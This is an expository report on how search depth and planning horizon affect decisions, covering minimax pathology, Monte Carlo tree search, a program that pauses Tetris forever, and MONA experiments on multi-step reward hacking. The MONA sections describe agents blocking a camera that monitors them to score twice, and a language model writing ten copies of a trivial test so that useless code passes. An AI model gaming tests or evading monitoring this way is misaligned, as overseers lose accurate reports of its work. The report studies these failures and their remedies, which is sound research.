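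| Search depth | Correct choices, P-game | Correct choices, similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Beal's later model reached the same conclusion by assuming that the moves from a position tend to have the same value. Wilson and colleagues help explain why this assumption works. Suppose both moves in a position lose, and the opponent has two winning replies to each. A move looks good only if the evaluation function gets both replies to it wrong. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a two-ply search mislabels the original position only 2 per cent of the time.

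Pearl doubted that real games have enough similarity to explain why deeper search improves play in them, and suggested that early endings matter too. In chess, checkmate can come at almost any depth, and the search can score such a position exactly. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes an analytic result that a pathological tree becomes normal if each position is terminal with a probability above some threshold. In the two-move recursion, if a fraction $q$ of positions at every level are finished games, with the usual share of wins, they contribute no error. The error then grows by a factor of $1.236(1-q)$ per ply, which is below 1 when $q$ exceeds about 19 per cent.

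P-games never end early, but some boards are decided before the last move. A full row of 1s, for example, is a certain win for the player who cuts horizontally. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, written in the 1980s) added a few such patterns to the evaluation function and ran matches in which one player looked further ahead than the other. The improved function was not pathological in any of the settings where the plain count of 1s was. Even in a 12-level game where the plain count behaved normally, the player who looked ten levels ahead won only 66 of 100 games with it, compared with 90 using the patterns. That difference is large, even with only 100 games per setting.

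The number of distinct values an evaluation function can return, its granularity, also affects whether searching deeper gives worse moves. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, explains that minimax removes the highest and lowest values as it works up the tree. With $b$ moves per position, each level discards $b-1$ of every $b$ values, so a high branching factor speeds this up. If there were few values to begin with, only two are left after several levels, and the program can again distinguish only "won" from "lost". Most chess programs can return thousands of different values.

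A deeper search can make the scores less accurate without making the choice worse. Wilson and colleagues describe experiments by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko on the king and rook against king endgame, where deeper search sometimes made the scores less accurate but the decisions better. The errors shifted all the scores in a similar way, which mostly preserved their order, and only the order affects which move a planner chooses.

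In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought these explanations together using simulations and experiments on real games. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that pathology in the simulations increased when the branching factor was higher, neighbouring positions were less similar and there were fewer distinct evaluation values. In this account, early endings are a special case of similarity. In two chess endgames, between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological, although deeper search still helped overall. A modified version of the African board game kalah was the first real game to show pathology consistently, but only with enough moves per turn.

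### Finding a path across a map

Pathology can also occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2008) studies characters crossing a map in a computer game, where the program must start moving before it has planned the whole route. The stated objective is a short path. The study uses five maps from a commercial role-playing game and 1,000 generated problems, each with a shortest route of length 90 to 100.

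Their algorithm examines every square within $d$ moves. For each square on the edge of this area, it adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. This estimate starts as the distance to the goal if there were no obstacles. The character walks to the edge square with the lowest total, and the algorithm searches again from there. After each search, the algorithm raises its estimate for the starting square if that looks too low. Without these corrections, the character could get stuck behind a wall forever.

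Luštrek and Bulitko ran every problem at depths from 1 to 10. In 92.8 per cent of the problems, increasing the depth by one made the path longer at least once. This criterion is easy to meet because each problem has nine chances to do so, and most problems had three such reversals or fewer. When they tested every square on the map separately, without correcting the estimates, only 3.9 per cent of squares had a depth at which looking one step further turned a correct first move into a wrong one. Most of the pathology therefore had to come from how the algorithm used its searches.

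They then changed the algorithm one part at a time and measured the share of wrong moves at each depth. A problem counts as pathological if this share rises at least once as the depth increases.

| Version | Pathological problems |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 93.7% |
| Pessimistic estimates | 86.1% |
| Moves judged without the corrected estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
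| Randomly chosen squares, no corrections | 16.9% |

Searching after every move made the largest difference among the changes to the travelling character. It shortened the paths by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 at depths above 1, but at depth 10 it multiplied the work per move by about 11. The standard algorithm walks all $d$ steps before it searches again, so a character that searches ten moves ahead searches a tenth as often. This cancels much of the benefit of depth and leaves neighbouring depths with similar results, so it is common for the deeper one to do slightly worse. The corrections matter because short-sighted characters return to the same places and benefit more from what they learned there.

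Distance estimates that ignore obstacles are never too long, and a deeper search compares more squares, so it may be more likely to choose one whose distance is badly underestimated. This idea is related to the optimizer's curse. To test it, Luštrek and Bulitko made the estimates pessimistic by reversing the sign of every error while keeping its size. Slightly fewer problems were pathological, but more of them were severely so, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed. With the pessimistic estimates, the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and close to optimal. No real program could use these estimates, because calculating them requires the true distance.

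The mistakes here are systematic, unlike the coin tosses in Pearl's game, because the character favours squares whose obstacles the estimate leaves out. But the character ends up walking further, which scores worse on the stated objective, so this is also an estimate error.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Many later programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use Monte Carlo tree search instead of searching every line to a fixed depth. This method grows its tree by one position at a time and spends more effort on promising moves. In UCT, its most common version, each iteration starts at the current position $s$ and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

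$$\bar{Q}(s_a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s_a)}},$$

where $s_a$ is the position after the move, $\bar{Q}$ is its average result so far from the viewpoint of the player to move, and $n$ counts visits. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. When the search reaches a new position, it estimates the value, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game or by asking a neural network. It then adds this result to the averages of all the positions on the way there. Once the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best average.

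With unlimited iterations, UCT finds the best move. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether its choices can get worse with more iterations before they improve. They built artificial games in which every position is won or lost. In a winning position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. For each parameter setting, they generated 500 games of depth 50 and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. To make the position evaluations realistic, they sampled them from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

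At a critical rate of 1, where every wrong move loses, larger search budgets led to worse moves for every combination of branching factor, evaluation function and $c$ tested. At a rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest with a high branching factor and a high $c$, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that, at a critical rate of 1, a large enough $c$ produces the pathology even if the program knows the true value of every position it visits. The search then spreads evenly over the tree, and averaging shrinks the difference between the moves. With two moves per position, their formulas give a share of won positions of 100 per cent directly after the right move and 0 after the wrong one. One level down the shares are 100 and 50 per cent, then 50 and 25, then 75 and 62.5, so the gap halves at every level. Over thousands of deep positions, the averages for the two moves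 are nearly the same. A minimax search would use the same true values correctly, so the failure comes from averaging them.

For a budget of 100 iterations, the theorem requires $c$ to be at least 330, which is extreme because the values lie between 0 and 1. The experiments showed pathology at much lower settings. It is still unclear whether the pathology affects real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. However, the rate varies between positions in chess, while their games hold it constant. UCT showed little or no pathology in P-games, where minimax does badly.

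### Replacing minimax

Minimax treats uncertain values as exact. As a remedy, Pearl proposed estimating the probability that each position at the search cut-off is won, then multiplying these probabilities to evaluate earlier positions. If a player's two moves lead to positions that the opponent wins with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the player loses with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and wins with probability 0.58. Nau tested this product rule on P-games. With 13 moves left, deepening the search from one ply to eleven raised correct choices from 62 to 68 per cent under the product rule but lowered them from 62 to 52 per cent under minimax.

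Better choices did not lead to many more wins. Nau had the two methods play each other in 3,200 ten-move games at each search depth, and the product rule won between 47.8 and 54.0 per cent of them. A second evaluation function raised its best result only to 54.9 per cent. The advantage was large at a few points in the game and small elsewhere, so a player who gained from one good move could easily lose that gain later.

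Wilson and colleagues' error-minimizing minimax calculates the probability of error alongside each value. At every position, it compares the result of searching further with a direct evaluation, and when they disagree it keeps the one with the lower error. In their worked example, direct evaluations are wrong 10 per cent of the time. At one position, both moves appear to lose and searching would raise the error to 19 per cent, so the program keeps the direct evaluation. At another, it uses the search because this lowers the error to 9 per cent. The final decision has an error of 9.1 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent if the program had always used the search.

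On 10,000 P-games with an artificial evaluation function that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, minimax and the product rule got worse as they searched deeper, but error-minimizing minimax did not. When the evaluation function counted 1s instead, the product rule came out slightly ahead. Zuckerman and colleagues later found a highly pathological version of kalah in which error-minimizing minimax beat ordinary minimax at every depth.

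The method requires the error rate of its evaluation function and assumes that the errors are independent. In real games, a function that is wrong about one position will often be wrong about the positions that follow from it. Wilson and colleagues also found no equivalent of alpha-beta pruning for the method, so the program has to examine the whole tree down to its depth limit. In a game like chess, where depth usually helps, ordinary minimax can search deeper in the same computing time and play better.

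## A search program that pauses Tetris forever

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII built two programs that play video games without being given an objective. Learnfun infers what counts as progress from a recording of a person playing, and playfun searches for button presses that produce more of it. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes how they performed on several Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) games. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was real. In Tetris, playfun paused the game just before losing and never resumed it.

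### Learning what counts as progress

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, which store values such as the score, the level and the player's position. Learnfun reads this memory at every frame of the recording, about 60 times a second, and ignores the picture and sound. It looks for values that go up, on the assumption that winning always makes some value rise.

Single bytes are not enough. In Super Mario Bros., the level number falls from 4 back to 1 when the player moves from World 1 to World 2. Learnfun therefore compares lists of bytes the way a dictionary orders words. Given memory locations $L_1,\dots,L_k$, memory $M'$ ranks above memory $M$ if, for some $p$,

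$$M'[L_p] > M[L_p] \quad\text{and}\quad M'[L_j] = M[L_j] \ \text{ for all } j<p.$$

When the world number comes first and the level second, 2-1 ranks above 1-4. The program builds each list by adding locations at random, keeping a location only if the ordering never goes down in the stretch of recording it is using. It does this for the whole recording, for each tenth of it, and for frames spaced widely apart.

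Each ordering then gets a weight equal to its net increase in rank from the first frame of the recording to the last, $v(M_n)-v(M_1)$, or zero if that difference is negative. Here $v(M)$ is the rank of memory $M$ among all the values the ordering took in the recording, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

These weighted orderings are playfun's stated objective. Some include values that rise however well the person plays, such as frame counters and the byte that tracks the position in the music. In the forum discussion *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu suggested giving such values less and less weight. Patashu then noticed that a counter that stops when the character is dying does carry information, which a recording with few deaths would not reveal.

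### Searching with 40 futures

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore the game's exact state. Murphy's first version tried every combination of buttons for a single frame and kept the best one. Mario twitched in place because one frame of input rarely affects progress in the next frame. The later version builds its moves from 10-frame snippets of the human recording. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds.

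In each round, Playfun takes the first 10 frames of every future as a candidate for the next move. It plays each candidate followed by each of the 40 futures, for 1,600 combinations, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. A candidate scores higher for futures in which the orderings rise. Playfun chooses the candidate with the highest score, replaces the futures that did worst overall, and extends the others with random snippets. An hour of computing on a fast desktop machine produced about 16 seconds of play.

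The length of each future is the search's horizon, and the number of futures limits the search much as a beam width does. The simplest score Murphy describes adds up the weights of the orderings that rose, regardless of how far each one rose.

### Why the pieces piled up

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall into a well ten columns wide, and a completed row disappears. The game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Playfun spent several seconds going in and out of the menus, then placed pieces without completing a line. Murphy called its placement "worse than random", but this was an impression, since he gives no results for a random player. Programs can play Tetris well. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) credits handcrafted controllers, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning with good solutions.

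Murphy guesses that the program has an incentive to stack pieces quickly instead of packing them together, because placing a piece immediately earns a few points, which probably looks like progress. The game's code, which *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* analyzes routine by routine, makes this more plausible. A completed line earns at least 40 points, but a piece that lands without completing one earns points only if the player holds Down until it locks in place. The game ignores sideways presses while Down is held, so the fastest way to score is to drop every piece straight down from where it appears, near the middle, which quickly loses the game.

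If the stated objective is the game's own score, the failure is optimizer-driven, because a player who completes lines will earn far more than one who only stacks. The short horizon may be part of the cause. On the slowest level, a piece drops one row every 48 frames and needs more than 900 frames to settle at the bottom of an empty well, so even the longest future ends before it lands. But holding Down cuts the fall to about 40 frames. Two long bars laid flat and a square fill a row, so if the game deals the right three pieces, a player can complete a line well within 800 frames. However, 40 futures made of random snippets will rarely contain the right presses for three consecutive pieces. To that extent the stacking is a search error, and more futures would help more than longer ones.

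The objective that learnfun extracted may also be at fault, because it may not favour completing lines even though the game's scoring does. If the score counts only whether an ordering rose, a few points for dropping a piece count as much as 1,200 points for clearing four lines at once. A future with a completed line would then score higher only if another ordering included the line counter, or if the extra room on the board led to further gains before the future ended.

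A program can play Tetris well without looking far ahead. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* also presents a program that considers every way of placing only the current piece and the next one. It rates the resulting board by a weighted sum of penalties, with the heaviest for gaps and ragged edges. In test runs it placed about two billion pieces in total. The sum even includes a small penalty for completing a line, so the points for lines don't explain the program's success. It survives because a tightly packed board leaves room for later pieces, and the penalties directly measure how well the board is packed. Berliner wanted chess programs to have this kind of knowledge about a pawn close to becoming a queen. The program also tries every placement, while playfun samples button presses, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the estimate or the search method matters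 more.

### Why the pause lasts

As the screen filled up, Murphy saw a little sensible play, probably because some of the futures playfun simulated now reached the end of the game. Then, just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun pressed Start and left it paused.

The chess programs that gave up pawns to delay the loss of a bishop evaluated the bishop as saved, but it was captured a few moves later. A paused Tetris game is never lost, so the program's estimate that pausing avoids the loss is correct however far ahead the program searches.

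A pause can even count as progress. The game advances a frame counter at every screen refresh, and Murphy's plots of the Tetris orderings appear to include such counters. An ordering that compares the score first and the frame counter second would rise during a pause, because the score stays the same while the counter goes up. It would fall if the game ended and a new one began, because the score returns to zero. Murphy doesn't identify which orderings led the program to pause, but any of this form would favour pausing.

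Applying the test requires an action that the designer would have preferred. By this stage no placement could save the game, so the obvious candidate is what a person would do, which is to lose and start again. The learned objective ranks that below pausing, which makes the pause an objective-driven failure. Looking further ahead from the same position would only turn up the same losses. (A horizon long enough to cover a whole new game might find a higher score at the end of it, but a score that ignores the size of a rise would give this little or no advantage over the pause.)

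Commenters on LessWrong separated the two behaviours in the same way in *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*. One asked why the program had not picked up on the rising Tetris score. Someone replied that it had, but that stacking blocks also earns points, and the search hadn't been deep or comprehensive enough to discover that completing lines earns more. Someone then answered that the question had been about the pause, which "would have persisted even with enough search depth to make lines".

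That seems right about the position in which playfun paused. A program that could complete lines would take much longer to reach a similar position, but it would eventually, since some sequences of pieces end the game whatever the player does. Considering longer futures might also make the program pause earlier, while the board was still manageable, because those futures would contain more losses and pausing avoids all of them.

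### Pausing, waiting and dying in other games

In Bubble Bobble, where a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles, pausing worked well. When the dinosaur was on its last life and in a tight spot, playfun paused the game for about a thousand frames. Each round of the pause used up 10 frames of every future and added new random snippets, until a promising one appeared. Playfun then resumed the game and quickly killed three monsters. The program has to commit to 10 frames every round, so pausing was its only way to keep searching without moving. Murphy suggests letting it skip a turn instead. The run got further than his own recording had, and a LessWrong commenter attributed the difference from Tetris to the dinosaur not being trapped.

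During development, Playfun sometimes got stuck in a worse kind of waiting. It gives more weight to snippets that seem to bring progress, and "press no buttons" usually brings some because the counters keep rising. The weight of that snippet sometimes grew until all 40 futures consisted of waiting. The objective still scored moving higher, since moving through the level would have raised Mario's position as well as the same counters, but the search no longer had any futures in which he moved. This is a search error, much like the one in Wang and Waibel's translation program, where long sentences crowded out the short ones. Murphy fixed it by capping the weights and keeping a few of the futures completely random.

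The horizon matters most directly when the character dies. In Super Mario Bros., memory changes little at the moment of death. The big change comes later, when the game returns Mario to a checkpoint. If a simulated future ends before then, the death looks harmless. Murphy remarks that the longest futures must extend past this delay, or the program "cannot properly avoid death".

Mario also jumped into the first pit of level 1-3. Murphy believed this was the best future the program had, because dying set Mario back only one screen, the orderings left out the number of lives, and the other futures were probably making no headway. He thought the program probably needed to consider more futures on this level. If so, the jump was a search error, because a route across the pit would have scored higher than dying and the search had not found one. The omission of lives from the orderings explains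 only why dying ranked above the other futures the search had found.

### The experiment that would settle it

Murphy had earlier blamed the search for a problem caused by the objective. In level 1-2, Mario kept jumping onto a ledge with coins and getting stuck in the dead end behind it. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on this, and added a procedure that went back and tried to improve earlier moves. A run that considered 50 possible futures took about a thousand hours. Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started over and reached the same place again.

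While writing the paper, Murphy found a mistake in the weights. The code used $v(M_n)$ alone instead of $v(M_n)-v(M_1)$, so an ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 got a weight of 0.5 when it should have got zero. With the weights corrected, Mario jumped up for the coins, came straight back down and finished the level on the first try. Murphy concluded that simpler searches might be good enough and that the orderings needed more work.

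Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for Tetris. Murphy's paper reports no rerun with longer futures, and in the abstract of a later talk, *Learnfun and Playfun*, Murphy promises new results on several games but doesn't mention Tetris. The experiment would be easy to set up in the emulator. To test the stacking, one could restore an early game state, add a handmade future that completes a line, and compare its score with those of the futures playfun had been using.

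| Score of the line-completing future | Cause of the stacking |
|---|---|
| higher at 800 frames | the search failed to find it |
| higher only when all futures are longer | the horizon was too short |
| no higher at any length | the learned objective |

A test of why playfun paused should start from the last state before it pressed Start. If the program still pauses when its futures are several times as long, but keeps playing once frame counters and similar values are removed from the orderings, the objective caused the pause. If longer futures alone make it keep playing, the LessWrong commenter was wrong and the pause was another effect of the horizon.

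## Longer planning horizons that make reward hacking possible

Murphy's programs combined a questionable objective with a short search, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the Tetris pieces pile up. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in experiments at Google DeepMind that kept a known flaw in the rewards and varied how far ahead the learning algorithm counted consequences. The trained systems exploited the flaw when the horizon was long, but not when it was one step.

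### From the full return to a single step

Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to maximize its return, the sum of all the rewards from the current step to the end of the task. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the return is

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T.$$

An action that earns nothing now can be the best choice if it makes a large reward possible later. The trained system therefore acts as if it had planned ahead, even if it never explicitly compares plans.

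Myopic (short-sighted) optimization keeps only the first term, $r_i$, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. On its own, this often produces a useless system, because most tasks require steps that pay off later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second reward, called non-myopic approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, and the system maximizes

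$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the approval. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. All the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, so training gives the system no reason to learn a long plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high return through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a better rating. MONA does not prevent this flattery, because the reward arrives at once. Farquhar and colleagues argue that leaving only single-step hacks is still progress, because these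 are often easier to detect and prevent.

### Blocking a camera to score twice

Their simplest experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera at the right end of the bottom row watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. But a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can leave one box there, push the other in unseen, and then push in the first for a second point.

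Farquhar and colleagues used tabular value iteration, which stores a value for every possible state and improves these values step by step. It starts with $V_0(s)=0$ everywhere and repeats

$$V_k(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V_{k-1}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. After $M$ rounds, the values account for the next $M$ steps and nothing later, so the number of rounds is the horizon. This is much like a fixed-depth chess search without an opponent.

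One starting position, worked out by hand, shows how the horizon matters when there is no approval. With columns counted from the left and rows from the bottom, the hole is at (1,1), the boxes are at (2,2) and (3,3), and the agent is at (4,2). The agent can score fastest by pushing the box nearer the hole left and then down into it, which takes 5 moves. To score twice, it can push the farther box to the left edge and then push the nearer one down into the bottom row, which blocks the camera on move 4. It then pushes the farther box into the hole on move 9 and the blocking box on move 13.

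| Horizon | Best result the agent can count | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no box, −0.04 | nothing useful, since all moves look equally bad |
| 5 | one box, 0.95 | the intended task |
| 13 | two boxes, 1.87 | blocks the camera |

The threshold depends on the starting position, and the experiment used random starts, so the mix of behaviours shifted gradually as the horizon grew. Farquhar and colleagues found that with perfect approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while agents with much longer horizons learned to block the camera. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

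To simulate approval, they first calculated the best policy for an ideal reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. The approval for an action was the value of the resulting state under that policy. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.9 to imitate an overseer with poor judgement.

The noise is large compared with the signal. Each step carries a penalty of only 0.01, so a useful move and a wasted one differ by about 0.02 in true value. Even the mildest noise plotted, 0.3, is 15 times that difference. An agent that looks one step ahead will mostly follow the noise. A longer horizon helps because the agent's calculation then includes the actual point for the box. This fits the finding that noisier approval required a longer horizon for good performance. Even with heavy noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent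 to do the task reliably and short enough to prevent camera-blocking. Very noisy approval was worse than no approval at preventing camera-blocking, perhaps because random bonuses sometimes lie along the route to the hack.

A designer using such a middle horizon needs to know how long the hack is. In a modified version with four semi-translucent boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without the agent using it. They point out that in practice nobody will know the hack's length in advance, so designers would have to choose a conservative horizon.

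They also trained small neural networks on the original task with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the data they released.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath's figures confirm the published contrast but come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication of the neural network result.

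Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA's short horizon only keeps networks from discovering the hack or also removes the incentive to use it. They started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. Since this network had already learned to block the camera, MONA must also remove the incentive to do so.

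### Tests that any program can pass

A second experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had only two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem described in words. It then wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Another copy of Gemini rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This rating counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

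Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training credited the test-writing step with its own reward and the later reward for the code, while MONA credited it only with its own reward. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured return than MONA, but its code did worse on held-out tests that the model had not written.

In the transcripts, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a solution that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. There were signs of the hack earlier in training. On a problem about capitalizing the words in a string, the ordinary model's tests contained only single words or nothing, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

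Both steps are necessary. Ten copies of an easy test earn nothing extra unless the code exploits them, and code that returns its input will fail good tests. Together, the two steps earn full marks for passing tests, and the code is short enough to incur almost no penalty.

The short horizon only removed the extra reward for making tests easy. It did not ensure that the tests were good, because the rating also gives full marks to ten copies of one correct test. The MONA model probably wrote reasonable tests because it already tended to and nothing in its training discouraged them. A model that started out writing lazy tests might have continued, since the one-step reward does not penalize lazy tests that are correct.

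Farquhar and colleagues had to handicap the model to get these results. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They think this subtly changed what the model tried during training. In a third experiment, where a model reviewed loan applications, ordinary training again produced a two-step hack and MONA did not.

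### Whether to blame the reward or the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a mismatch between what designers want and the reward they specify. Their experiments suggest another explanation, that the planning horizon is responsible because it determines whether the mismatch has any effect. Their Camera Dropbox experiment allows a direct comparison because they also ran value iteration on the ideal reward, with a full horizon, to construct the approval.

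| Reward | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for every box | no camera-blocking | blocks the camera |
| 1 point for the first box, −1 for each further box | no camera-blocking | pushes in one box, as intended |

The lower left entry is an inference. An agent that cannot count a second box has no reason to treat the two rewards differently. The hack requires both the flawed reward and the long horizon.

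In the worked example, blocking the camera scores 1.87 and the intended behaviour scores 0.95, so the failure is objective-driven by the test from the start of the report. The long-horizon agent calculates the stated objective correctly. If the full return is the stated objective, the short-sighted agent makes an estimate error, and this error keeps it from exploiting the designers' flawed reward, as it did for the vehicle at the fork with a horizon of 12. One could also say that MONA's designers have replaced the objective with the one-step reward plus approval, in which case the short-sighted agent makes no error. As with discounting, the code is the same under both descriptions.

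The fault therefore lies in the misspecified reward, but knowing this is a poor guide to when the fault will matter. The length of the planning horizon explains that better, and shortening it is a possible remedy when nobody can repair the reward. Designers can fix a reward only if they notice that something is wrong with it, whereas shortening the horizon prevented camera-blocking without anyone having to recognize it as a hack.

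### An outer loop that brings back the long horizon

A system's planning horizon can be longer than its designers think. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience until their clicks are easier to predict. A learner that optimizes only immediate reward should have no incentive to change its audience, since the benefit comes later.

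They test for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting now but adds a full point to the next step. In the long run, a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The designers want a short-sighted learner, so they intend it to defect. Krueger and colleagues trained simple learners with a discount factor of 0, and these almost always defected.

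They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and the discount factor stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often cooperated. Learners that cooperated on one step had usually cooperated on the previous step too, so they scored higher and population-based training copied them.

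Part of the explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners inside it. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximized total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so a second mechanism must exist.

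That mechanism is correlation, and it can work without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor to 0 as well, and in three of five runs it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience comes from the top left and bottom right of the table, where the previous and current moves match. If they match in a share $w$ of the experience behind each estimate, defecting appears to be worth $\tfrac12 - w$ and cooperating $w - 1$. Cooperating looks better once $w$ exceeds three quarters, because the benefit of having cooperated before is counted as a benefit of cooperating now.

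By the report's test, these two mechanisms are different failures. If the objective is long-run reward, the outer loop finds a behaviour that does increase it, and the designers' mistake was relying on a short horizon to keep that behaviour from being found. If the objective is immediate reward, as the designers intended, defecting always scores half a point more, and the Q-learner rates cooperating higher because of an estimation error.

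Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in topics they are shown and visit more or less often depending on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. It caused less change than ordinary training at accuracies below 60 per cent and more at accuracies above that. These effects on readers are built into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify them but not how large they are on a real platform.

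As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner collects the benefit of each cooperative move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to its original level, although it still reached up to 20 per cent with ten learners and one-step intervals. The remedy did not work well for the recommender. They conclude that a performance measure specifies only the designers' ends, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. A short horizon therefore works as a safeguard only if it applies to every procedure that selects among the learners, including any comparison developers make between finished versions.

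### What a short horizon leaves open

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could wait until the second step and write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The length penalty discourages this, but the shorter horizon does not. The system also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step, which can be a single click or a whole answer, no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

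A short horizon does not rule out multi-step hacks. The first move of a hack may happen to look good on its own, and once the system has made it, the rest may fall within its horizon. A longer horizon also does not always bring a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 in total and one looking two steps ahead earns −91. Two paths with the following rewards would have this effect.

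| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The upper path is ahead by 2 points after one step, the lower path is ahead by 18 after two, and the upper path is far ahead after three. Whether a given horizon is safe therefore depends on the task, and a designer cannot assume that the danger rises steadily with each added step.

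A system with a short horizon might still reason its way to actions that benefit other episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from the agent but gives 10 points to the agent from the previous episode. An agent that cares only about its own episode should press the first button. But if it expects the next agent to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that agents who press the second button end up with 9 points each, and so press the second button while still caring only about its own episode. This is a thought experiment about a system that reasons about copies of itself, which is far beyond the agents in Camera Dropbox.

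How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value of each resulting state under an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. MONA will usually miss strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, MONA would lose such moves without any benefit, since the reward for winning has no flaw to exploit.

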